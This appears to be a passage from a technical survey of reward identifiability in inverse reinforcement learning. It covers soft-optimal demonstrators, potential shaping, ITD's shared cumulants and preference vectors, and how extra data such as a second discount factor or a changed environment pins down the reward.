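$$Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}, \qquad \pi(a|s) = e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda}.$$

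The state value is a soft maximum of the action values. At $\lambda = 1$, it exceeds the largest action value by at most the logarithm of the number of actions.

Their Theorem 1 starts from any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, and any function $v$ of the state. There is then exactly one reward for which $\pi$ is the soft-optimal policy and $v$ is its value:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')].$$

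At most one reward is consistent with a given policy $\pi$ and value function $v$. Taking logarithms of the equation for the policy gives $\lambda \log \pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - v(s)$. Replacing $Q(s,a)$ with $f(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$ and rearranging gives $f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$.

It remains to show that the formula works for every $v$. Give an agent the reward $f$, and let $V$ be the value it actually achieves, which might turn out to differ from $v$. Putting $f$ into the equation for $V$ gives

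$$V(s) = v(s) + \lambda \log \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, \exp\Big(\tfrac{\gamma}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') - v(s')\big]\Big).$$

Write $g(s) = (V(s) - v(s))/\lambda$ for the gap between the two. Then

$$e^{g(s)} = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, e^{\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[g(s')]}.$$

The right side is a weighted average. Let $g_{\max}$ be the largest gap in any state. No next state has a larger gap, so the average is at most $e^{\gamma g_{\max}}$, which gives $g_{\max} \le \gamma g_{\max}$. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, $g_{\max}$ can't be positive. The same argument for the smallest gap gives $g_{\min} \ge \gamma g_{\min}$, so $g_{\min}$ can't be negative. The gap is therefore zero everywhere, and $V = v$. The action values are then $\lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s)$, and the equation for the policy gives back $\pi$, which completes the proof.

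### Counting what is left

Cao and colleagues also reach the result by counting. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the reward consists of $|S||A|$ unknown numbers. The policy supplies $|A|-1$ independent numbers in each state, because the probabilities must add up to 1. That makes $|S|(|A|-1)$ observations, which leaves

$$|S||A| - |S|(|A|-1) = |S|$$

free numbers, one for the value of each state. With 100 states and 5 actions, the observer has 400 equations for 500 unknowns.

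The two-room world has four unknowns and two observations, which leaves two free numbers, $v(A)$ and $v(B)$. Raising both by the same amount only adds a constant to every reward, which doesn't affect behaviour in any environment. So only the difference $v(B) - v(A)$ matters, which is how much better off the demonstrator is in B than in A.

A demonstrator's choices depend only on the sum of an action's immediate reward and the value of the states it leads to. One extreme way to split this sum is to set the value $v$ of every state to zero, which makes the reward $\lambda \log \pi(a|s)$. An agent with this reward gains nothing by reaching one state instead of another. Every soft-optimal demonstrator, however farsighted, therefore behaves exactly like some agent that acts only on its immediate rewards.

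### Three rewards for the same demonstrator

The original demonstrator in the two-room world takes the action that leads to B with probability 0.8. With $\lambda = 1$, the logarithms of its probabilities are $-0.22$ for actions that lead to B and $-1.61$ for actions that lead to A. The formula then gives

$$\begin{aligned} f(A,\text{stay}) &= -1.61 + v(A) - 0.5\,v(A), \\ f(A,\text{move}) &= -0.22 + v(A) - 0.5\,v(B), \\ f(B,\text{stay}) &= -0.22 + v(B) - 0.5\,v(B), \\ f(B,\text{move}) &= -1.61 + v(B) - 0.5\,v(A). \end{aligned}$$

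Setting $v(A) = 3.22$ makes the reward for staying in A zero, so the results are easier to compare. If B's value is 2 higher than A's, then $v(B) = 5.22$. The reward for moving out of A is then $-0.22 + 3.22 - 2.61 = 0.39$, the reward for staying in B is $-0.22 + 5.22 - 2.61 = 2.39$, and the reward for moving out of B is $-1.61 + 5.22 - 1.61 = 2$. The table gives the rewards for this difference in value and two others.

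| v(B) − v(A) | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.39 | 2.39 | 2 |
| 2.77 | 0 | 0 | 2.77 | 2.77 |

In the first row, the reward is 1.39 for each step that ends in B. In the middle row, it is 0.39 for ending in B and 2 for beginning there. In the last row, it is 2.77 for each step that begins in B. A penalty of 2.77 for each step that begins in A differs from the last row's reward only by a constant, so it isn't a separate case.

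To see why the behaviour is identical, consider the demonstrator's choice in A. Odds of 4 to 1 for moving mean that moving must be worth $\log 4 = 1.39$ more than staying. Part of this can come from the immediate reward and part from the better position on the next step, which counts at half weight:

$$1.39 + 0.5 \times 0 \;=\; 0.39 + 0.5 \times 2 \;=\; 0 + 0.5 \times 2.77 \;=\; 1.39.$$

Under the first reward the demonstrator moves only for what it gets now, and under the last only for what it will get later.

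### Rewiring the rooms

Now suppose we swap the effects of the two actions, so that *stay* takes the agent to the other room and *move* keeps it where it is. The demonstrator still gets the same reward for each combination of room and action. How often will its steps end in B?

Under the middle reward, an agent in A can go to B for a reward of 0 or stay in A for 0.39. In B, it can stay for 2 or go to A for 2.39. Whichever room it ends in, it gets exactly 2 more by starting from B, so B is still worth 2 more than A. Ending in B instead of A gives up 0.39 in immediate reward and gains $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ in future value. The net advantage of 0.61 gives odds of $e^{0.61} = 1.85$ to 1 in favour of B, or a probability of 65%.

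Under the first reward, the rooms are equally valuable and ending in B carries a penalty of 1.39, so the odds of the demonstrator ending in B are 1 to 4, or 20%. Under the last reward, both actions earn the same reward and the future value is 1.39, so the demonstrator still ends in B 80% of the time.

The demonstrator might also become more patient. If the rooms stay the same but the discount factor rises to 0.9, the better position on the next step counts for 0.9 of its value instead of half.

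| v(B) − v(A) | Ends in B, original rooms | Ends in B, actions swapped | Ends in B, original rooms with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 65% | 90% |
| 2.77 | 80% | 80% | 92% |

After the swap, the log-odds of ending in B are always $v(B) - v(A) - 1.39$. Since $v(B) - v(A)$ can be any number, the record from the original rooms is compatible with any probability of ending in B strictly between 0 and 1. Even unlimited observation of this demonstrator in those rooms would give no basis for predicting where it ends up after the swap.

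The figure of 20% also depends on whether the reward is attached to actions or to rooms. In the first row of the table of rewards, the 1.39 is the reward for moving out of A and staying in B, the two actions that used to lead to B. If the demonstrator instead valued arriving in B, it would still end there 80% of the time. Behaviour in the original rooms can't distinguish these two preferences, because the same actions always led to B.

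### Potential shaping

The formula in Theorem 1 has the form of potential shaping, which was first developed to help agents learn. Designers sometimes add rewards for progress so that an agent doesn't have to reach a distant goal by luck, but these rewards can encourage the wrong behaviour. Suppose an agent gets 1 for each step that begins in B, and its designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move from A into B. For an agent that starts in B, staying there is worth 2, but going back and forth is worth 3.33, so the agent will keep leaving B to collect the bonus for returning.

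Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that don't come from a potential, a function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state. Their remedy is to add

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for each transition from $s$ to $s'$. With $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = 6$, the agent still gets 3 for entering B, but it loses 3 for each step it stays there and 6 for leaving. Staying is now worth $-4$ and going back and forth $-4.67$. Both values are 6 lower than they would be without any bonus, so staying is still the better choice.

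The potential works like advance information about how good each state is. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial action values include the potential. Under a broad class of action-selection rules, an observer could not tell the two learners apart from their behaviour.

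*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change that is safe when nothing is known about the environment. With any other change, the best policy for the new reward could be a bad one for the old.

Theorem 1 addresses a different question, because it assumes a fixed, known environment. For a perfectly optimal agent in one environment, many reward changes besides potential shaping leave behaviour unchanged, such as lowering the reward of an action the agent never takes. A soft-optimal agent would then take that action even less often, so only potential shaping, with potential $\Phi = -v$, leaves its behaviour unchanged.

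Shaping is safe in every environment, but the three rewards disagreed after the swap because $f(s,a)$ contains an average over next states, $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$, calculated with the old transition probabilities. When the actions change their effects, that term still averages over the old next states, so it no longer cancels. If the other two rewards in the table differed from the first by a shaping term that used the actual next state, all three would predict 20%.

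An observer can't guarantee such agreement by letting the inferred reward depend on the next state as well, as $R(s,a,s')$. Skalse and Abate prove that a soft-optimal policy determines such a reward only up to potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution, which is any change that keeps the expected reward for each state and action the same. $S'$-redistribution can raise the reward for one possible next state and lower it for another to compensate, and it can change the reward for impossible transitions arbitrarily. In the original rooms, staying in A never led to B, so the reward for that transition could have been anything. After the swap, that transition happens every time the agent chooses to stay in A.

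They find the same two kinds of ambiguity for an agent that applies the soft-optimal formula to ordinary optimal values, computed without entropy bonuses. Leaving out the bonuses changes which rewards fit a given demonstrator, as it did with IQ-Learn and ITD, but doesn't reduce the ambiguity.

### The same result in econometrics

Economists had long known about this ambiguity. According to Kang (2026) in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Magnac and Thesmar established it in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice, where a person's choices look random because of temporary shocks the observer can't see. They showed that two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities only if they differ by a potential that depends on the state.

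Their result carries over because the two models coincide. Kang proves that with Gumbel shocks of unit scale and zero mean, the economists' agent has the same action values as an entropy-regularised agent with $\lambda = 1$. If the mean isn't zero, all the action values shift by a constant, which doesn't affect the choices.

Economists usually deal with the ambiguity by choosing one action, called the anchor action, and fixing its reward in every state. In John Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, and its payoff is part of the model's specification. Kang calls fixing the anchor's reward a normalisation, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. This is fair when the aim is to explain the recorded choices, but predictions about a changed environment can depend heavily on the anchor.

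Suppose an economist assumes that staying in either room of the two-room world has zero reward. This fixes $v(A) = 3.22$ and $v(B) = 0.45$, so B is worth 2.77 less than A. The reward for moving is then 2.77 out of A and −2.77 out of B. This reward function fits the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly, and it implies that after the swap the demonstrator would end in B only 1.5% of the time.

### General state spaces and unvisited actions

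The proof of Theorem 1 compares the states with the largest and smallest gaps, which always exist if there are finitely many states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to general spaces of states and actions, including continuous ones such as a car's speed and steering angle. Its tasks last a fixed number of steps, so the potential can change from one step to the next and must be zero after the last.

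By their theorem, an observer who knows the demonstrator's policy in every state, including states the demonstrator never reaches, can determine the reward up to potential shaping. If the observer knows only what the demonstrator's trajectories look like, the reward could also take any value for combinations of state and action that the demonstrator reaches with probability zero.

Some of these combinations don't matter. In a continuous space, the probability of choosing one exact steering angle is zero, so changing the reward for that angle alone won't affect anyone's behaviour. But if there were a third room, C, with no way in, the demonstrator's record would contain nothing about C, and the observer couldn't predict how the demonstrator would behave if someone opened a door to it.

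With a finite set of actions, a soft-optimal demonstrator has some chance of taking every action in each state it visits, so an observer with unlimited data sees every action in every reachable state. The assumption of unlimited data is least realistic here. At $\lambda = 1$, a demonstrator takes an action worth 20 less than the best one at most about twice in a billion choices. The theorem assumes the observer sees such actions, but an observer of real drivers never would.

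Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also apply the theorem to rewards that are weighted sums of known features. A change in the weights has no effect on behaviour exactly when the resulting change in reward is potential shaping, apart from combinations the demonstrator never reaches. The set of such changes doesn't depend on the true weights. It can be much smaller than the full set of potentials, because most potentials aren't weighted sums of the features. If the two-room world has three features (beginning in A, beginning in B, and moving), the only undetectable change is adding the same number to the first two weights.

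### When the ambiguity matters

An observer usually needs to know the reward for some application. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proposes judging a data source's ambiguity by whether that ambiguity causes problems for the given application. Skalse and Abate develop this idea into a general framework.

Rewards can be grouped by anything computed from them, such as a policy, a set of action values or a ranking of policies. Two rewards belong to the same group if they give the same result. For a source of data, a group contains the rewards that the observer can't tell apart, and for an application, it contains the rewards that would do equally well. The ambiguity is harmless if every group for the data lies inside a single group for the application, because all the rewards that fit the data then work equally well for the intended use.

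Further processing of the data can't distinguish between two rewards that produce the same policy, because anything calculated from that policy is the same for both.

The ambiguity is harmless for one common use of the reward, training a new agent in the same environment, as long as the demonstrator really is soft-optimal. Skalse and Abate prove that all the remaining rewards rank all policies in the same order. For example, under each of the three rewards in the table, always moving is worth 1.85 more than always staying if the agent starts in A and 1.85 less if it starts in B. If the demonstrator is instead perfectly optimal, an observer learns which policies are best but, except in trivial cases, can't rank the rest.

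The demonstrator's choices reveal how it ranks the actions available in each room, but not how much it would prefer one room to the other, even if the environment stays the same. Suppose someone offers to carry the demonstrator from A to B before it starts. The offer is worth $v(B) - v(A)$ to it, which is 0, 2 or 2.77 under the three rewards and could be any other number.

Using the reward in a different environment is much riskier. Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities change even slightly in a single state, the observed behaviour no longer guarantees the right optimal policy. They measure how much two rewards disagree with a distance that is 0 when both rank all policies identically and never exceeds 1. For any observed behaviour, some of the rewards that explain it are at a distance of 1 from each other in the new environment, or arbitrarily close to 1. The same is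 true if the discount factor changes, provided that actions have some influence on the next state.

A tiny change in the environment can greatly change the demonstrator's behaviour. Suppose the actions have their original effects, except that the door sticks and one in a hundred attempts to leave A fails. If B is worth 1,000 more than A in the original rooms, the formula makes the reward for leaving A about 499 lower than the reward for staying, and the demonstrator leaves only because reaching B makes up for the loss. A 1% chance of failure reduces the expected gain by about 5, which is enough to reverse the demonstrator's preference. Once the values have adjusted, it tries to leave A only 9% of the time. If B were instead worth 1,000 less than A, it would try to leave 99% of the time. When the door works properly, it tries to leave 80% of the time in both cases.

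These rewards are far larger than the differences that show up in the demonstrator's choices. Under the three rewards in the table, the figure stays at 80%, to the nearest percentage point, with the sticking door. The theorem allows rewards of any size, so an observer with good reason to think the rewards are moderate can be more confident in predictions about a slightly altered environment. The observer couldn't extend that confidence to an environment with the two actions swapped, where the same three rewards gave predictions from 20% to 80%.

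## What do learned cumulants and preference vectors mean?

Demonstrations from a single agent leave one number per state undetermined in the reward. ITD uses demonstrations from several agents and assumes that their rewards share the same cumulants. It learns these cumulants, which are features of the world, and a preference vector of weights for each agent. Together they look more specific than a reward. In CoinGrid, one cumulant responded to red coins, so a large weight on it seems to mean that an agent likes red coins. That interpretation is justified only if no other cumulants and weights would explain the same demonstrations equally well.

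The definitions of the two ITD losses are enough to work out which others would. At an exact solution, the products $\Psi^k(s,a)^\top w^k$ predict demonstrator $k$'s choices, and for every demonstrator

$$\Phi(s,a) = \Psi^k(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi^k(s',a')\big].$$

Any change to $\Phi$, $\Psi^k$ and $w^k$ that preserves both the predictions and this equation gives another solution.

### Changing the axes

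Take any invertible matrix $A$ with $d$ rows and columns, and replace

$$\Phi \to A\Phi, \qquad \Psi^k \to A\Psi^k, \qquad w^k \to A^{-\top}w^k,$$

where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $A$. The predictions stay the same because

$$(A^{-\top}w^k)^\top A\Psi^k = w^{k\top}A^{-1}A\,\Psi^k = w^{k\top}\Psi^k.$$

The equation for $\Phi$ still holds because $A$ multiplies both sides. The inferred rewards don't change either, so no test of the rewards can detect the difference.

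Three demonstrators from the two-room world show that different cumulants can explain the same behavior. One heads for B, one heads for A, and one switches rooms, each with probability 0.8. Two cumulants, one for ending in B and one for moving, can explain all three. Replacing the cumulant for moving with the sum of the two works equally well.

| Demonstrator | Weights on "ends in B" and "moves" | Weights on "ends in B" and the sum |
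|---|---|---|
| Heads for B | (1.39, 0) | (1.39, 0) |
| Heads for A | (−1.39, 0) | (−1.39, 0) |
| Moves | (0, 1.39) | (−1.39, 1.39) |

In the last column, the demonstrator who likes moving seems to dislike B as much as the one who heads for A does. The angle between their preference vectors also changes from 90 to 45 degrees. A single weight therefore has no fixed meaning, and neither does the angle between two agents' vectors. An observer who grouped drivers by the angles between their preference vectors could get different groups from two equally good solutions.

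Linear relations between the vectors do stay the same. The first two demonstrators have exactly opposite vectors in both columns, and a vector halfway between two others would stay halfway between them.

The bound on how much a learner loses by using a demonstrator's policy also depends on the choice of axes. It includes the distance between two preference vectors times the maximum length of a cumulant vector. For the demonstrator who heads for A and the one who moves, this product is 2.77 with the first pair of cumulants and 3.10 with the second, even though the tasks are the same.

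The same ambiguity affects models of human ratings. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) learn shared reward features and individual weights from people's choices between chatbot responses. Any invertible matrix can mix the features without changing the fit, so they interpret only whole reward directions, which already combine features and weights. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* presents a similar model as a way to uncover the criteria behind people's preferences. Without further assumptions, such a model can find the range of rewards that the criteria can produce, but not the separate criteria.

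Choosing the features in advance avoids this problem. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that each recovered weight then belongs to a specific feature, which makes the reward easier to interpret. ITD lacks this advantage but doesn't need a list of features.

### A potential shared by all the demonstrators

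Even with fixed axes, the cumulants can change. Choose any function $H(s)$ that assigns $d$ numbers to each state, leave the preference vectors alone, and replace

$$\Psi^k(s,a) \to \Psi^k(s,a) + H(s), \qquad \Phi(s,a) \to \Phi(s,a) + H(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[H(s')\big].$$

This raises the scores of all actions in a state by the same amount, $w^{k\top}H(s)$, which cancels from the predicted probabilities. The equation for $\Phi$ still holds because the new terms in $\Psi^k$ contribute exactly $H(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[H(s')]$. This is potential shaping with a vector instead of a single number, and demonstrator $k$'s potential is $w^{k\top}H(s)$.

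A cumulant that responds only at red coins is therefore one of many possibilities. Another could also add reward for each step towards a red coin and subtract it later, and would explain the demonstrations equally well. The CoinGrid cumulants did peak at the coins, but the two losses don't require this. Something else in the training must have favoured this, perhaps the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions.

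### What sharing the cumulants gains

If an observer studied $K$ demonstrators separately, each demonstrator would have its own potential with $|S|$ free numbers. Sharing the cumulants replaces these $K$ potentials with the single function $H$.

This gains nothing if the preference vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. There can then be at most $d$ demonstrators. For any potentials $f^1, \dots, f^K$, the equations

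$$w^{k\top}H(s) = f^k(s), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K,$$

have a solution in every state. One $H$ can therefore reproduce any combination of separate shapings.

With more demonstrators than cumulants, at least one demonstrator's preference vector is a weighted sum of others' vectors, and that demonstrator's potential must be the same weighted sum of their potentials. If the vectors span all $d$ dimensions, this leaves $d|S|$ free numbers instead of $K|S|$, and adding demonstrators with the same cumulants doesn't reduce that further.

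Consider just the demonstrators who head for B and for A. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be how much more valuable B is than A to each of them. Apart from constants, their rewards must have this form:

| Demonstrator | Reward for beginning in B | Reward for ending in B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads for B | $g_1$ | $1.39 - 0.5\,g_1$ |
| Heads for A | $g_2$ | $-1.39 - 0.5\,g_2$ |

With two cumulants, each demonstrator can have its own, so $g_1$ and $g_2$ can be any two numbers. With one cumulant, one demonstrator's reward must be a multiple of the other's. The multiple can only be −1, so $g_2 = -g_1$, and being in B lowers the second demonstrator's reward by as much as it raises the first's.

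That is a real gain. If *stay* and *move* swap effects and the first demonstrator then ends 65% of its steps in B, the second must end 35% there. But $g_1$ can still be any number, so the observer can't tell whether the figures will be 65% and 35%, 20% and 80%, or something else.

The gain also depends on assuming that one cumulant is enough. With two, the same demonstrations are compatible with preference vectors that aren't opposites. A linear relation between learned vectors is therefore good evidence only if the learner has no more cumulants than it needs. Filos and colleagues chose the smallest number that performed well, which helps. In CoinGrid, though, they used four cumulants with demonstrators who collected either red or green coins. If those were the only two goals, two cumulants would have been enough, and sharing four did not narrow down the reward for either goal.

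### Strong preferences or consistent choices

The length of a preference vector is also ambiguous, because ITD learns each demonstrator's preferences divided by an unknown temperature. Suppose a new demonstrator heads for A 94% of the time, or with odds of 16 to 1. Its weight on a cumulant for ending in B is −2.77, compared with 1.39 for the demonstrator who heads for B. The new demonstrator may care twice as much about where it ends up, or it may care the same amount but choose more consistently.

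The difference matters when comparing people. If there were only enough money to heat one room, choosing it by adding up the demonstrators' weights would favour people who choose consistently, whether or not they care more. Not knowing the demonstrators' temperatures (how randomly they choose) also weakens the linear relations between preference vectors. Vectors that point in opposite directions still do after each is rescaled, but a vector halfway between two others may no longer be halfway.

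Consistency can be compared if everyone has the same goal. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn one reward from several experts who each compare pairs of trajectories. Expert $k$ prefers the first trajectory with probability

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_k(R_1 - R_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the trajectories' total rewards, and $\alpha_k$ measures how far to trust the expert. A negative $\alpha_k$ means that the expert systematically prefers the worse trajectory. Only the product of trust and reward affects the data. But since the experts share a reward, fixing the largest trust at 1 determines the rest, apart from a constant in the reward and a reversal of all the signs.

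That reversal is dangerous because an agent trained on the reversed reward would do the opposite of what it should. To choose the right sign, Hosseini and colleagues assume that most experts are reliable. In simulations that met this condition, their method chose correctly about 99% of the time. Reversing all the signs is harmless in ITD because it is the change of axes $A = -I$, which leaves every reward unchanged. But ITD can't compare temperatures in this way, because each demonstrator can have a different goal.

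*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that choices alone cannot determine rewards in a model where each response has an average reward and a noise level. Multiplying all the averages and noise levels by the same positive number leaves every preference probability unchanged, so an observer needs information from outside the choices. Knowing how likely a response is to exceed each of two fixed thresholds is enough to determine its average reward and noise level.

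### What sparsity can justify

ITD's sparsity penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, so its size depends on the choice of axes. For the three demonstrators in the earlier table, the total is three times 1.39 with the first pair of cumulants and four times 1.39 with the second, so the penalty favours the first pair, which has separate cumulants for ending in B and for moving. The penalty may also explain why the CoinGrid cumulants were so readable, since agents that each want one colour need the fewest nonzero weights if each colour has its own cumulant. The penalty had little effect on ITD's performance, which makes sense because changing the axes doesn't alter the rewards.

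*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) proves when sparsity is enough to find the right axes in supervised learning, where many tasks share features and each task has its own weights. If the tasks are varied enough, the data determine the features up to an invertible matrix. If the learned weights must also be as sparse as the true ones, the features are determined up to order and scale. The proof assumes infinitely many tasks. For each feature, the tasks that don't use it must together use all the others, and the weights on the features that a task does use must vary freely.

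These assumptions about the world can be false. Suppose one demonstrator likes B and moving equally, while another likes B as much as they dislike moving. Each demonstrator needs two weights if B and moving have separate cumulants, but only one if the cumulants are their sum and difference. The sparsest explanation therefore has no separate cumulant for B. Similarly, if every driver who likes speed also tolerates small gaps between cars, sparsity favours a single cumulant that combines the two.

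Predictive accuracy wouldn't reveal the mistake, because different axes can fit the data equally well. Lachapelle and colleagues note that, for the same reason, a model's fit to held-out data can't guide the choice of penalty strength. In their tests on images of simple shapes, where they knew the true features, sparse weights recovered those features well at some penalty strengths, even when the features were strongly correlated.

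The sparsity penalty doesn't determine the scale either. Making the cumulants and successor features ten times larger and the weights ten times smaller changes no prediction but cuts the penalty to a tenth. Even the second pair of cumulants would then have a lower penalty than the first pair at its original size. Lachapelle and colleagues recommend normalising the features to prevent this, but ITD's two losses contain no such constraint. The penalty also can't remove the shared potential $H$, because $H$ doesn't change the weights. Lachapelle and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover learning from demonstrators, because its labels depend directly on the shared features, whereas a demonstrator's choices depend on its own successor features.

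Other assumptions can replace sparsity. *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (2023) also starts with features known up to an invertible matrix. It assumes that some features cause the outcome while others are only associated with it, and that this division can vary between tasks. These assumptions again leave only the order and scale of the features undetermined.

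Eldagla and colleagues compare their method with LoRe, an earlier one with a different restriction, which requires each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. This limits the possible changes of axes, but it also means that one feature can't represent people who want opposite things. On artificial data full of such disagreements, LoRe with one feature predicted 51% of choices, compared with 89% for their method. With two features, LoRe also reached 89%. The demonstrators who head for A and B would also need two cumulants under LoRe's rule, so they would lose the benefit of sharing one.

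### Finding features through varied behaviour

Features can also come from the environment rather than from anyone's preferences. *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks* (Grimm, Higgins and colleagues, 2019) first learns features that can change independently, such as an object's position and colour. It then divides each feature into ranges and trains one policy to reach each range. With three features and five ranges, GPI can combine these 15 policies to achieve at least 216 goals, as long as the order of the steps doesn't matter. The choice of axes affects what the agent can do, because a policy for a mixture of position and colour wouldn't control either one separately. But a demonstrator may not care about the features that an agent can control independently.

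*Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi et al., 2025) proves that a method called Contrastive Successor Features can learn features that match the true state up to a linear transformation. The agent receives a random vector, called a skill, and earns reward for changing its features in that direction. An encoder learns features from which it can infer the skill, given two successive observations. The proof assumes that the skills are diverse and span the whole space, and that the feature changes follow certain distributions. In simulated robots, the match was close when the agent observed its state directly, and worse when it practised only a few fixed skills.

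So even this method leaves the axes undetermined, although its skills are known because the learner assigns them. ITD has to infer each demonstrator's preference vector and can't collect more varied behaviour.

### Testing the vectors without reading them

To test whether the preference vectors describe individuals, Eldagla and colleagues predicted each person's held-out choices twice, once with that person's own vector and once with a randomly chosen other person's. The result doesn't depend on the axes used to express the vectors. On artificial data with known individual preferences, people's own vectors were 40 percentage points more accurate. On two real datasets of chatbot ratings, there was almost no difference, even though the model had given every person a different vector. Adding an artificial preference to one of the real datasets raised accuracy from 54% to 83%, so the method can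 detect strong individual preferences with that amount of data, but it might miss weaker ones.

The same test would work for drivers. If driver B's successor features and weights predicted driver A's held-out actions as well as driver A's own did, the difference between their weights would not show how their preferences differ.

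## What further data or assumptions narrow the reward down?

Even with unlimited data on one soft-optimal demonstrator, an observer can't determine one number per state, and watching demonstrators with other goals in the same environment doesn't help. In the two-room world, apart from a constant, the only missing number is $g = v(B) - v(A)$, how much better off the demonstrator is in B than in A. The demonstrator's reward must be $g$ for each step that begins in B plus $1.39 - 0.5g$ for each step that ends there. To find $g$, the observer has to observe behavior under the same reward in different circumstances, assume something about the reward's form, or obtain some rewards directly.

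### The same reward under two discount factors

Suppose the observer can also watch someone with the same reward but a different discount factor, $\gamma'$. Both rooms offer the same choice of where to end the step, so beginning in B is always worth exactly $g$ more than beginning in A. Adding the immediate reward for ending in B to the discounted value of being there gives the log-odds of ending in B:

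$$(1.39 - 0.5g) + \gamma' g = 1.39 + (\gamma' - 0.5)\,g.$$

At $\gamma' = 0.5$, $g$ cancels, so the original record gives no information about it. At $\gamma' = 0.9$, the log-odds are $1.39 + 0.4g$. The three earlier rewards have $g = 0$, $2$ and $2.77$, so the log-odds are 1.39, 2.19 and 2.50, and the probabilities of ending in B are 80%, 90% and 92%. An observer who sees the agent end in B 90% of the time can solve for $g = (2.19 - 1.39)/0.4 = 2$.

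Cao and colleagues give the general condition. A change in the reward escapes notice only if it is potential shaping for both demonstrators at once. They call a pair of decision problems value-distinguishing if the equation

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s'|s,a)\,\tilde w(s') \quad\text{for all } s, a$$

holds only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. If the pair has this property, at most one reward fits both demonstrators, apart from a constant. The equation must hold for every state and action, but it has only two unknowns per state, so the condition usually holds when the actions have varied effects. For linear systems with quadratic rewards, which Kalman studied, two different discount factors are always enough.

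In a numerical test with 10 states and 5 actions, Cao and colleagues first fitted a reward to one policy with $\gamma = 0.95$. They ran the fit from six random starting points, and each time the fitted reward reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true reward. When they added the policy for $\gamma = 0.25$, they recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

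A deadline can similarly narrow the reward down with a single demonstrator. On its last step, the demonstrator has no future to consider, so it acts as if $\gamma$ were zero. The log-odds are then $1.39 - 0.5g$, and the demonstrator ends in B 80%, 60% and 50% of the time under the three rewards. One step earlier, the figure is again 80% under all three. Cao and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment where the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within $d$ steps, a deadline of $d+1$ steps is enough. The observer needs many runs and must know any final payoff and assume that the reward doesn't change as the deadline approaches.

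These results require the demonstrators to share a temperature as well as a reward. If the more patient demonstrator were less random, with a temperature of 0.63, it would end in B 90% of the time even with $g = 0$. The data can still reveal some false assumptions. If the second demonstrator headed for B more often from one room than from the other, no shared reward would fit both records. In practice, an observer seldom knows how patient a person is, let alone finds two people who differ only in patience.

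### Different environments and the rank test

The observer could instead keep the discount factor fixed and change what the actions do. If *stay* and *move* swap effects, the log-odds of ending a step in B are $g - 1.39$, so a demonstrator that ends 65% of its steps in B after the swap must have $g = 2$.

Rolland and colleagues turn the value-distinguishing condition into a calculation. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. Two demonstrators with the same reward determine it up to a constant exactly when

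$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_{|A|}} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1.$$

The rank is the number of independent columns. There are $2|S|$ columns, but one dependence always remains because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change anyone's behaviour, so the required rank is $2|S| - 1$. In the two-room world this is 3, and both the new discount factor and the swapped actions achieve it.

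Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. The test also succeeded on a grid of 100 squares where one demonstrator had a 40% chance of a random move and the other had a 20% chance. If the two demonstrators share an environment but have different discount factors, the condition simplifies to requiring that the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked vertically, have rank $|S|-1$.

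The right rank guarantees an answer only with unlimited data. The next table compares four ways to learn $g$ in the two-room world, all with rank 3. The last column shows roughly how many choices the observer must see in each of the two settings to estimate $g = 2$ with a standard error of 0.5.

| Second setting | Change in log-odds per unit of g | Choices needed in each setting |
|---|---|---|
| Actions swapped | 1 | 40 |
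| γ = 0.9 | 0.4 | 430 |
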